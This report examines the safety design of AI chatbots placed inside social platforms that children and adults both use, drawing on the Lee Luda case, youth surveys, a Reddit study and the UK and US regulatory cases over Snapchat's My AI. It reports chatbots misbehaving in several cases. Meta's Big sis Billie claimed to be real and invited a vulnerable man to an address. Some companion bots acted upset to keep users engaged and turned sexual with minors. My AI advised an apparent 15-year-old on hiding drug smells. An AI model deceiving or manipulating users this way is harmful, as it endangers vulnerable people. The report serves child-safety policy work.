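# Safety design for AI chatbots inside social platforms used by both children and adults

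## What changes when a chatbot is placed inside a social network?

An embedded chatbot is an AI system that converses or acts inside a social platform, using the platform's accounts, messaging or feeds. People come across it when they open Instagram, Snapchat or X to reach other people, sometimes in the same list as their friends. A standalone chatbot such as ChatGPT or Replika has its own app or website, which people have to seek out.

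Companies put chatbots inside social networks well before ChatGPT. In 2016 Microsoft opened a Twitter account for a chatbot named Tay and shut it down 16 hours later, after it began posting misogynistic and racist tweets (Lee, 2021, *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*). In 2023 Meta released chatbots modelled on celebrities such as Tom Brady and Kendall Jenner, which users could talk to one on one in WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger (Fortune, 2023). By August 2026 Meta, Snapchat and TikTok all had chatbots, according to *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a study for the Virginia legislature.

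Adults, teenagers and often children below the minimum age use the same social platforms, and the operator often does not know which group a user belongs to. A chatbot will give a 12-year-old the answers it gives a 40-year-old unless it adjusts them for age, which depends on the platform having users' ages right.

### Graphs, feeds, messages and language models

A social platform records which accounts are friends, follow each other or exchange messages. This network of accounts and links is called the social graph. A feed is the scrolling list of posts a user sees in the app. In the oldest design, the feed contained posts from accounts the user had chosen to follow. Resharing then let posts travel from friend to friend, and more recently software has begun to pick posts from anywhere on the platform. Almost every real platform mixes the three designs, according to an essay published by the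 Knight First Amendment Institute that traces this progression.

A recommendation system chooses which posts each user sees. It estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or keep watching each post, and puts the posts with the highest estimates first. Companies also care about outcomes such as advertising revenue and whether people come back next month, but they cannot easily trace those to a single ranking decision, whereas they can see immediately whether a user engaged with a post. Platforms can use the same kind of software to suggest accounts to follow or chatbots to talk to.

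Direct messages are private conversations between two accounts or within a group. The platform collects them in an inbox, where most people expect to find someone they know.

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, software that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model takes the conversation so far, plus instructions and any other information the operator supplies, and generates a likely continuation as its reply. No one writes the replies beforehand, and JCOTS points out that even the developers do not know in advance how a model will answer a given prompt. They narrow the range with further training and hard-coded limits, but users can still prompt well-trained models into misbehaving. A platform therefore cannot review a chatbot's answers before release the way a publisher reviews a page.

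A companion chatbot is one that a person uses for friendship, emotional support or romance, so an assistant that a platform offers for recipes and homework can become one without any change to the product. JCOTS concluded that policymakers gain nothing by separating "AI companions" from general chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same technology and design features.

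### Four placements

Platforms have put chatbots in four main places. Snapchat's My AI is an assistant listed in the inbox among the user's chats with friends. Meta's "Big sis Billie" was an AI character, which is an embedded chatbot with its own name and personality. It had an Instagram profile and chatted with users in Messenger. Grok answers in public threads on X when a user tags its account. Meta AI, the company's general assistant, can join a group chat when a member types its name after an @ sign.

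The table compares each placement with a standalone app. Operators often change these settings, so the table describes the usual arrangement.

| | Standalone app | Assistant in the inbox | AI character with a profile | Bot in public threads | Bot in a group chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds it | People who look for it | Anyone who opens their messages | Anyone who meets the profile in search, a feed or a suggestion | Anyone who reads the thread | Every member, once one person calls it |
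| What it knows about the user | The conversation and the sign-up details | The conversation, plus whatever the platform passes on from the account | The conversation, plus whatever the platform passes on from the account | The thread and the asker's public posts | The messages that members direct to it, and sometimes the surrounding chat |
| Who else sees its output | Nobody, unless the user shares it | Nobody, unless the user shares it | Nobody for private chats, everyone for its posts | Everyone who can see the thread | All members |
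| Whether it can start contact | By notification, while the app is installed | By a message in the inbox, if the operator allows it | By a message or a post, if the operator allows it | It usually waits for a tag, but its reply reaches people who did not ask | It usually waits for a member to call it |
| What remains when the user leaves | Whatever the company keeps | The chat history, and the chatbot itself if the user stays on the platform | The profile, which other people go on using | The public replies | The other members' copies of the chat |

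The plainest difference is reach. A standalone chatbot requires a download or at least a visit, and usually an account, and a parent who looks at the phone may notice a new icon. An embedded chatbot is added to an app the family has already accepted. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Schatz's office (2025) noted that Meta's chatbots were available on platforms used by more than 60 percent of American teenagers. That figure counts teenagers who could encounter a chatbot, a much larger group than those who talk to one. Still, it shows the difficulty of adding a chatbot intended for adults to a mixed-age platform, where children are already users.

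A social platform also starts with far more information about a user than a new standalone chatbot, which has little beyond what the person types. The platform may hold years of posts, friendships and viewing history, and its designers choose how much of that record the chatbot receives. Senator Markey's office (2023) warned Meta about this, describing how social media companies build precise user profiles and use them to target advertising. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, observe that many companion apps rely on subscriptions and use intimate conversations to improve their own models, rather than mainly selling them into advertising markets. A platform funded by advertising has an additional use for what people confide. For children, the signals that could reveal a user's real age are also the personal data that they most need the platform to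 handle sparingly.

In a private chat, a company can at least try to fit the answer to the person who asked. In a public thread or group chat, other people read the answer too. An adult may ask a crude question under a popular post and get an answer suited to an adult, which a 13-year-old scrolling past will also read. Few such replies spread widely. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites research on Twitter in which fewer than one in 100,000 tweets got 1,000 retweets. But nobody can reliably predict which replies will spread, so a platform cannot be careful only with the ones that will reach many young people.

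Contact is harder to compare because standalone apps can also send notifications, but on a social platform, messages from an AI character appear alongside messages from friends and look much the same. Platforms have rules to keep adult strangers away from children, and even those have failed. Markey's office recalled that Messenger Kids, Facebook's service for children aged 6 to 12, once let children get around the protections against talking to strangers. A chatbot supplied by the platform doesn't count as a stranger under such rules, so the operator has to write separate ones.

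Such rules must address more than age, because even a perfect age check would let vulnerable adults through. Thongbue Wongbandue, a New Jersey retiree with cognitive impairments, died in 2025 after a fall on his way to meet the chatbot Big sis Billie. It had told him it was real and repeatedly invited him to an address, according to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*. The Express Tribune's *Love, lies, and AI* reported that Meta would not explain why it allowed its chatbots to initiate romantic conversations.

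A chatbot is also harder to leave when it is inside a social network. A user can delete a standalone companion app and lose nothing else. On a social platform, the user's friends are in the same place as the chatbot, so a teenager who wants to stop talking to it either keeps opening the inbox where it appears or gives up the group chat where classmates make plans. If the teenager closes the account, replies in public threads and other people's chats may remain. With a standalone companion, the company can also end or change the relationship. Eom and colleagues describe users' grief after Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 and after OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model, among people who had built a bond around those features. Their interviews covered 20 committed adult users recruited on Reddit, so they offer no direct evidence about minors.

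### Lee Luda, 2020 to 2021

Most of these problems arose at once in South Korea. On 23 December 2020, Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched a chatbot on Facebook Messenger called Lee Luda, or Iruda, whose persona was a 20-year-old female college student. People chatted with Luda as they would with a friend. Today's chatbots compose their replies, but Luda selected its replies from a database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* explains.

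More than 750,000 people used Luda within about three weeks, and most of them were young. In early January, when Luda had some 320,000 users, 85 percent were teenagers and 12 percent were in their twenties, according to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*. Lee put the teenage share of the later, larger total at over 80 percent. Both figures probably include 18- and 19-year-olds, so the share under 18 was lower, but neither newspaper gives it. The data regulator later produced a firmer number for the youngest group, finding that Scatter Lab had collected the personal information of 39,000 children under 14 through Luda, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). That is about one in twenty of the 750,000. Scatter Lab had set no age limit at sign-up.

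Some users drew Luda into sexually explicit conversations and then posted instructions online so that others could do the same. Luda also produced hateful replies about lesbians, disabled people and pregnant women. Scatter Lab at first responded that it had a keyword filter and that Luda needed more training. Critics thought the problem began with the design. Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of the car-sharing company Socar, argued that a company that had considered the risk of sexual harassment would have chosen a different age and gender for the character. Jeon Chang-bae of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association criticized the lack of simulations and beta tests before the public launch. Scatter Lab suspended the service on 12 January 2021.

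By then a complaint about privacy had overtaken the first. Scatter Lab also ran Science of Love, an app that analyzed how much affection there was in conversations people submitted from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging app. Users discovered that the company had built Luda from those conversations, and some said that real names and bank account numbers had been exposed. Scatter Lab said in a statement that it had already removed names, email addresses and all numbers, according to Buaeri in *Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed*. On 12 January a petitioner on the South Korean president's website demanded that the company destroy the data. On 15 January Scatter Lab promised to discard Luda's database and conversation model once the official investigations ended, according to Koo in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

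On 28 April 2021, South Korea's data regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, announced that it had found eight violations of the data protection law and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900. This was its first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. The commission rejected the company's account of how it had cleaned the data. It found that Scatter Lab had trained its algorithms on 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. The company had relied on a mention of "new service development" in its terms, but the commission held that nobody could have foreseen the chatbot Luda from those words.

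Jo lists the other findings in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, both through Luda and through its older apps. It had processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent. It had kept the data of members who had closed their accounts, and had not destroyed or separately stored the data of members inactive for more than a year. It had also posted material on the code-sharing site GitHub, including 1,431 messages that still contained first names, places and relationships.

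All eight violations concerned data. The law that the commission enforces did not cover the other problem, which was that a character with an adult persona held sexual conversations with a largely teenage audience. The remedy for children was the company's own commitment to restrict the service for under-14s, which would not have affected most of the teenage users.

The penalty was small, at roughly 170 won (15 US cents) for each person whose messages the company had used. Much later, in June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court took a sterner view and ruled for users who had sued. It rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the messages and that the training counted as scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports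 that the court awarded 100,000 to 400,000 won per user and that the company appealed.

Scatter Lab had meanwhile moved to a standalone app, the role-play service Zeta. Asia News Network (2025) reported that Zeta had nearly one million users in 2025, most of them teenagers, who spent an average of 2 hours and 46 minutes a day on it. Teenagers evidently seek out such chatbots even without a social platform, so removing chatbots from social platforms would not by itself keep teenagers away from them.

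## How many young people use these chatbots, and what is known about the effects?

Most American teenagers have used an AI chatbot. Estimates of how many have used one as a companion range from about one in eight to nearly three in four, mainly because the definition of "companion" varies between surveys. Very little of this research separates chatbots inside social apps from other chatbots.

### Use of any chatbot

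The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization that takes no policy positions, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Sixty-four percent said they used chatbots (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*), and about three in ten used them every day (Pew Research Center, 2025). The most common purposes were looking for information (57 percent), schoolwork (54 percent) and fun (47 percent). Only about half of the parents said their teenager used chatbots.

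Pew did not survey anyone under 13, the minimum age for the most popular chatbots, but Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. The results, published in October 2026, showed that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used "an AI chatbot or companion". The share was 36 percent at age 9, 55 percent at 11 and 73 percent at 13, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The question combined chatbots and companions, so the survey did not measure how many young children have used a companion chatbot.

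Common Sense Media's earlier survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, conducted on 18 to 26 March 2026, found that 58 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds had used chatbots (*AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, 2026). The lower October figure probably does not mean that use fell, because the October survey appears to have counted only AI use in free time. The March survey included schoolwork, and 47 percent of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI did so on a school device.

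Few of these children seem enthusiastic. In the October survey, only 15 percent of 9- to 12-year-old users and 11 percent of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". The gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other screen medium in the survey. The Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that many of them use it like a search engine.

Chatbot use varies a good deal between countries. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed nearly 2,850 adolescents for *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* and found that 46 percent in Brazil, 36 percent in the United States and 20 percent in France used chatbots daily. In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom named AI in the title of its May 2026 research summary, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation*. US percentages are a poor guide to use in Brazil or France,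 and there is no reason to expect them to fit Britain better.

### What counts as a companion

The best-known figure comes from an earlier Common Sense survey of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that 72% had used an AI companion, which the survey defined as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you ...". This covered purpose-built apps such as Character.AI and Replika, and also ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them in the same way, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The survey excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions, according to slides by Michael Robb, its lead author.

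Many respondents may not have kept to that distinction. In the survey, 46 percent said they used companions as a tool, 12 percent for emotional support, 9 percent as a friend and 8 percent for romance, according to the California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. Common Sense's total of 72 percent for companions is also hard to reconcile with the 64 percent Pew found a few months later for chatbots of every kind, since anyone who has used a companion has used a chatbot. Common Sense counted teenagers who had tried a companion even once, which may explain part of the gap. Its figure for regular use, at least a few times a month, was 52 percent.

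Common Sense Media (2025) also takes a side in the policy debate, recommending in its survey report that nobody under 18 use AI companions. That is no reason to doubt its sample, but its headline figure uses the broadest definition.

Pew asked about particular uses and got much lower numbers. Sixteen percent of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice.

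Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. The sample includes adults, so the 33 percent is not a rate for minors. Most respondents who had AI companions did not rate the relationship highly. In most countries they were more likely to rate it medium than high or low, although almost half of the Australians rated theirs as high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland.

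Nearly half of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters (a broad category) with a chatbot, according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*.

| Survey | Respondents | When | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 in the US, aged 13 to 17 | April to May 2025 | Ever used an AI companion, including ChatGPT used as one | 72% |
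| Reuters (Ipsos BVA survey) | 3,800 in four European countries, aged 11 to 25 | Early 2026 | Discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot | Nearly half |
| Common Sense Media | 1,032 AI users in the US, aged 9 to 17 | March 2026 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| Gault (Gallup survey) | Over 16,000 in 16 countries, aged 15 to 22 | Published November 2026 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
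| McClain and colleagues (Pew survey) | 1,458 in the US, aged 13 to 17 | September to October 2025 | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues (Pew survey) | The same | The same | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |

How often young people use AI this way matters as much as how a survey words the question. Of the 37 percent of young AI users who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, more than a third did so less than once a month. Only 13 percent of young AI users did so at least weekly. The 13 percent figure is more useful than the 72 percent figure for a platform deciding how much to spend on protecting heavy users. On an app with tens of millions of teenagers, 13 percent is still a very large group.

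### Inside social apps or outside them

These figures sort use by purpose and do not show where the conversations took place. Usage by brand shows this only in part. In Pew's survey, 59 percent of teenagers used ChatGPT, 20 percent used Meta AI and 9 percent used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Character.AI is a standalone service. Meta AI has its own app but is also available inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and the 20 percent combines use in the app and on those platforms. At least 60 percent of American teenagers are on Meta's platforms, so most of those with access to Meta AI there did not report using it.

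In Common Sense's March 2026 survey, 40 percent of children named ChatGPT as the AI they used most, and only 2 percent named a social media AI such as Meta's, Grok or Snapchat's. This is the closest thing to a direct measure of embedded chatbot use in these surveys, but it covers only the AI each child used most. A teenager who does homework with ChatGPT every day and confides in Snapchat's My AI once a week would be counted under ChatGPT.

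The surveys probably also miss some use of embedded chatbots. The March questionnaire listed ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Claude and Copilot as examples of chatbots, but not Meta AI, My AI or Character.AI. A child who uses only the chatbot in the Snapchat inbox might well have answered no when asked about using chatbots. Questions about use also don't cover people who encounter an embedded chatbot without using it, for example by reading Grok's replies under other people's posts.

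Platforms could fill much of this gap from their own records. The press reported figures on the teenage share of Lee Luda's users only a few weeks after the chatbot launched. A platform can count the accounts that open a chatbot and track how often and how late at night they return, although any breakdown by age depends on the accuracy of the ages it has on file.

### What young people report

Some young people find it easier to talk to a chatbot than to a professional. In the European survey, 51 percent said it was easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 49 percent for healthcare professionals and 37 percent for psychologists. More said it was easy with friends (68 percent) and parents (61 percent). Among Americans aged 9 to 17 surveyed in March 2026, only 5 percent would take their feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first, but this rose to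 14 percent among those who often felt lonely. Of the children who had discussed such things with AI, 39 percent said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. A quarter said they sometimes felt AI understood them better than most people did.

In the same survey, 17 percent of young chatbot users said a chatbot had said or shown them something that wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. Axios reports that 34 percent of users in the 2025 survey, which covered companions, had felt uncomfortable with something the chatbot had said or done. These figures measure how common such experiences are, but not how serious, because each question covers both a crude joke and a sexual advance.

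Twenty percent of young users said it would be very or somewhat hard to give up AI for a month, as did 42 percent of daily users. Common Sense Media calls this a sign of dependency. But the question covered all kinds of AI, and a student who relies on it for essays would also find a month without it hard.

### The Drexel study of overreliance

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines what attachment to a chatbot involves, using posts from Reddit, a site of public discussion forums. The researchers, from Drexel University, collected 895,600 posts from 260 forums and kept those with words related to attachment, overuse and distress. They used a language model to identify posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, based mainly on stated ages and partly on mentions of parents, teachers or exams. They also used the model to extract quotations,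 and kept only those that matched the original post exactly. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 users. Software grouped quotations with similar meanings, and two of the researchers read the groups and sorted them into 53 topics under seven themes.

The benefits were often specific. One user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and realized that their assigned gender did not fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Some wrote scenes of panic into a role-play because that was easier than explaining the panic to someone. Several valued getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment.

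Other posts described loss of control. Users gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, or kept choosing the chatbot even as exams approached. One had a panic attack after waking up and finding the site down. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot was not real. Some chatbots encouraged this by acting upset when users said they would be away. Users also reported that characters became sexual when they did not want this, in one case after the user had said they were underage.

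According to the researchers, users become attached because the chatbot responds to what they have just said, seems to remember a shared past, and has a stable personality. Together these features make users feel that the relationship is mutual. The same features appear in both the helpful and the harmful accounts, so a designer cannot remove the risk by deleting one bad feature. Some users who wrote about age restrictions accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing the whole service. One described the app as a way of managing their mental health that was no longer available to them as a minor.

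The study cannot show how common these experiences are. Guilt, stigma, academic trouble or loss of control came up in 1,730 of the 3,930 posts (44 percent), and always-available emotional support in 1,553 (40 percent), but all of the posts had already passed a filter designed to find attachment and distress. The instructions for choosing quotations also gave priority to dependence. People whose use has become a problem, or who have just lost access to a character they loved, have much more reason to post than a teenager who tried a chatbot twice and got bored. The filter would probably have dropped that teenager's post anyway.

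The ages are also uncertain. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95 percent of the posts that the model labelled as teenage matched the researchers' reference labels, but the model missed 26 percent of the posts that the researchers had labelled as teenage. Nobody verified the posters' ages. Namvarpour and colleagues therefore do not extend their findings beyond this collection of posts to teenagers in general. The services named in the quoted accounts are Character.AI, Replika, ChatGPT and Janitor AI. People use these through dedicated apps or websites, so applying the findings to a chatbot in a social inbox is an inference.

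### Does companion use cause loneliness?

Surveys keep finding that young people who use AI more are lonelier. In Gallup's study, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. In Common Sense's March 2026 survey, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. Average happiness was 7.9 out of 10 among daily users and 8.5 among children who never used AI. The Common Sense figures cover all AI use, including the summaries at the top of search pages, so they are weaker evidence about AI companions than they may seem.

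Such a pattern could arise in several ways. Talking to a chatbot might take up time that a teenager would otherwise spend with friends, or make friends seem demanding by comparison. Or lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots because nobody else is around. Something else, such as anxiety or a move to a new school, could also cause both loneliness and chatbot use. Gallup found that young people with no friends, online or in person, were especially likely to have no trusted adult outside the family, which might also lead them to confide in a chatbot. Older teenagers use AI more, so if they are also lonelier, loneliness and AI use would rise together even if neither affected the other. Surveying each person only once cannot distinguish between these explanations, as both Gallup and Common Sense acknowledge.

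Restricting chatbots should help if chatbots make teenagers lonely. But if teenagers turn to chatbots because they are already lonely, a restriction takes away something they use to cope, as some of the Reddit users complained.

Researchers can follow the same people over time, measuring loneliness and chatbot use at the start and again months later. They then check whether heavy use predicts a rise in loneliness among people who began equally lonely, and whether loneliness predicts a rise in use. A 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults found both, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app maker's website. The article also cites short experiments in which a session with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can bring relief for an evening and still displace friendships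 over a year. Following people over time does not rule out outside causes, such as a family breakup during the year that increases both loneliness and chatbot use.

Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* (2026) follows the same children, aged 8 to 17, every year, and its latest edition has a chapter on AI. Its interviews with this small group can show how a child's habits change and how the child explains the change, but they cannot measure an average effect.

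Random assignment deals with outside causes because the groups should be alike on average in everything except chatbot use, including how lonely they were at the start. A later difference larger than chance would produce is then evidence that the chatbot caused it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely relative to the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), saw more people in person and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after people went back to AI (−0.16, p = 0.02).

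This experiment is better evidence of cause than any of the surveys, and its result is surprising because 84 percent of participants mainly used AI for productivity. Participants said that without AI, they asked other people for help. The experiment was not designed to test companion chatbots or effects on children, and the result could differ for a teenager with few people to ask. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have influenced how they described their social lives.

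A comparable trial with minors would raise an ethical problem, since few parents or review boards would let researchers give 13-year-olds a companion chatbot to see whether it harmed them. Asking existing users to stop for two weeks is easier to defend, although some would need another source of support. Platforms could also test single features, for example by randomly choosing which teenagers' AI characters can send the first message, and measuring sleep, loneliness and time with friends as well as engagement. On a social platform the two groups would mix, because teenagers without the chatbot still share group chats with classmates who have it. Researchers would therefore do better to assign whole schools or friendship groups, although this requires many more participants.

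## How do minors come across a chatbot on a social platform?

A minor may find a chatbot already in their inbox, or come across one through search results, a directory of AI characters, a profile, a friend's message or an advertisement. Each route requires a separate design decision about minors, so a platform that blocks one may leave the others open.

### A chat pinned in the inbox

When a platform pins a chatbot to the top of the inbox, the effect on minors depends on whether the chat appears before they ask for it and whether they can remove it. Snapchat's My AI is the best-documented case, largely because the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out what Snap had told it in *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024).

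Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. On 27 February it launched My AI, which runs on OpenAI's language models, for subscribers to Snapchat+, the paid version of the app. Snap sometimes releases features to subscribers first to see how its most engaged users receive them. On 19 April it made the chatbot available to all UK users.

Those subscribers were younger than Snapchat's users as a whole. In March 2023, about 25.5 percent of daily Snapchat+ subscribers in the UK were aged 13 to 17, compared with about 14.5 percent of all daily UK users, according to figures Snap supplied in May 2024. Before the general release, this age group made up about 35.5 percent of My AI's average daily users. The trial therefore exposed an unusually young group to the least tested version of the product. In April, when everyone had access, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 13 percent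 of My AI's monthly users, although monthly and daily figures are not strictly comparable.

Snap could have limited the trial to adults. It already told OpenAI whether a user's stated age was between 13 and 17, and it later used the lower of the user's stated age and the age its own systems inferred. But Snap used this information to adjust My AI's answers, not to decide who got the chatbot. An adults-only trial would still have included teenagers who had given a false birthday. Snap would also have learned less about how teenagers would use My AI, which is a reason to run a separate, closely watched trial with them later.

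Originally, only Snapchat+ subscribers, who paid $3.99 a month, could remove the My AI chatbot from the chat screen, and it came back if they cancelled, according to SlashGear's *Here's How To Remove 'My AI' Chatbot From Your Chat Screen*. In a November 2023 risk assessment, Snap acknowledged that non-subscribers could not remove My AI from the top of their chat feed. Snap saw this as a privacy risk because these users might wrongly think that My AI was processing their data even if they never used it.

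The same assessment described My AI as "off by default", by which Snap meant that it collected data only once a user interacted with the chatbot. That reasonably describes the data collection, but a 13-year-old opening the app found the chatbot already there. A rule that AI features must be off by default therefore needs to specify whether "off" covers visibility as well as data collection, which matters for the EU guidelines on such defaults.

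Users with free accounts now have more control. According to fone.tips, a how-to site, any user can unpin My AI or clear it from the chat feed, which hides it until the user next interacts with it. Parents can also use Family Centre, Snapchat's parental supervision tool, which links a parent's account to a teenager's and gives the parent information and controls. It first let parents see whether their teenager was using My AI, and by February 2024 it let them switch the chatbot off. My AI still appears by default until a teenager or parent acts, and a parent can act only after linking the accounts.

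### The UK investigation of My AI

In March 2023 Snap asked the ICO for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda. They met on 20 April, the day after My AI's general release. Snap at first declined to share its risk assessment, calling it a "live document". On 19 May the ICO formally demanded every version.

Under UK law, a company must assess the risks to people's rights before it starts handling personal data in a way likely to put those rights at high risk. If a high risk remains after safeguards, the company must consult the ICO before it begins. Snap wrote its first assessment three days before the February launch and had produced four versions by the end of May. In all four, Snap recorded a high remaining risk to 13- to 17-year-olds and marked it "accepted", but it had not consulted the ICO.

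On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice. If finalised, it would have required Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate risk assessment. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK at the time of the investigation, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of aiming advertising at teenagers, handling sensitive data on a large scale, and young users not understanding what happened to their data. In its first two assessments, Snap stated that being 13 to 17 "compounded" the risks but listed no extra safeguards for that age group.

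Snap replied that the "high" rating was a mistake. A senior executive signed a witness statement saying that staff had judged the risk to children to be medium with safeguards in place, and that nobody had noticed the wrong entry in successive versions. The ICO accepted the explanation but remarked that Snap had repeated an important error four times in a process it called rigorous.

On 22 November Snap submitted a far more detailed fifth assessment. It covered the risk that teenagers would overshare with My AI or rely on it too heavily for emotional support, which might leave them isolated or lonely. Its safeguards included age-adjusted answers, information for parents, and a notice on first use telling teenagers to speak to an adult if they were unsure about something My AI had told them.

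The ICO decided on 21 May 2024 that Snap's fifth assessment met the legal requirements and that Snap had not broken the duty to consult, so it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. Stephen Almond, an executive director at the ICO, called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" (ICO, 2024).

The decision covers only Snap's compliance with two duties as of 22 November 2023, nearly nine months after the first launch. The ICO did not decide whether My AI is suitable for children, or whether a chatbot should be pinned in a 13-year-old's inbox at all. It made no findings on Snap's wider handling of My AI data and did not endorse Snap's conclusions, for example that people would be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine. Still, the investigation had practical effects. Snap rewrote the first-use notice in December 2023 and added the parents' off switch while the case was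 open.

### The US cases against Snap

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had been checking whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement. On 16 January 2025, it announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department, which would decide whether to sue. The complaint alleged "risks and harms to young users" (FTC, *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). The FTC did not publish the complaint, so outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether the problem was My AI's answers, its place in the inbox or something else.

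The commissioners disagreed along party lines. MediaPost's *Snap's My AI Poses Risk To Young Users, FTC Alleges* reported that three Democrats voted for the referral at a closed meeting that the two Republicans did not attend. One of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, who was about to become the agency's head, called the meeting "farcical" and argued that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He promised a fuller statement if the Justice Department filed the complaint. Snap told ConsumerAffairs that the complaint was based on inaccuracies. The referral shows that three commissioners saw reason to believe Snap was breaking the law or about to break it, but it provides little evidence of how My AI affected users.

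West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, sued Snap in Kanawha County on 5 November 2026, alleging that the company had misled families about Snapchat's safety and rushed My AI to minors without adequate testing. The suit also covers sexual exploitation and compulsive use, according to *McCuskey sues Snapchat for child safety, cites two deaths* (Dickerson, 2026). No court has ruled on any of these claims.

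According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state objects to Snap testing My AI on Snapchat+ subscribers, who it says included thousands of teenagers. The complaint quotes Snap's description of Snapchat+ as a way to "test new features at scale". The British figures support the state's point that the test group included many minors, but they don't show whether the testing was adequate. The complaint also cites tests reported by *The Washington Post*, in which My AI advised a tester posing as a 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana.

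Another allegation is that My AI can access a child's location even in Ghost Mode, the setting that hides a user's location from friends. Snap told the ICO that My AI used only a user's city or region, and only if the user had given Snapchat access to their location. Both accounts could be true, because the app treats Ghost Mode and location access as separate settings. A child who turns on Ghost Mode may reasonably expect it to hide their location from a chatbot listed among their friends.

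### Search and directories

Minors can also find chatbots by searching, and the platform controls which results they see. Instagram places teenagers in a "13+" content setting by default, which they can loosen only with permission from a parent who has set up supervision. According to Meta's *Instagram 13+ content settings for teens*, parents can also choose a stricter setting, Limited Content, which removes more search results.

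Such filters work better for posts than for chatbots, because nobody can review a chatbot's replies in advance. A character called "Study buddy" with a picture of a desk could pass a search filter and still engage in sexual role-play. The platform would have to test how the character responds to teenagers to decide whether it belongs in their search results.

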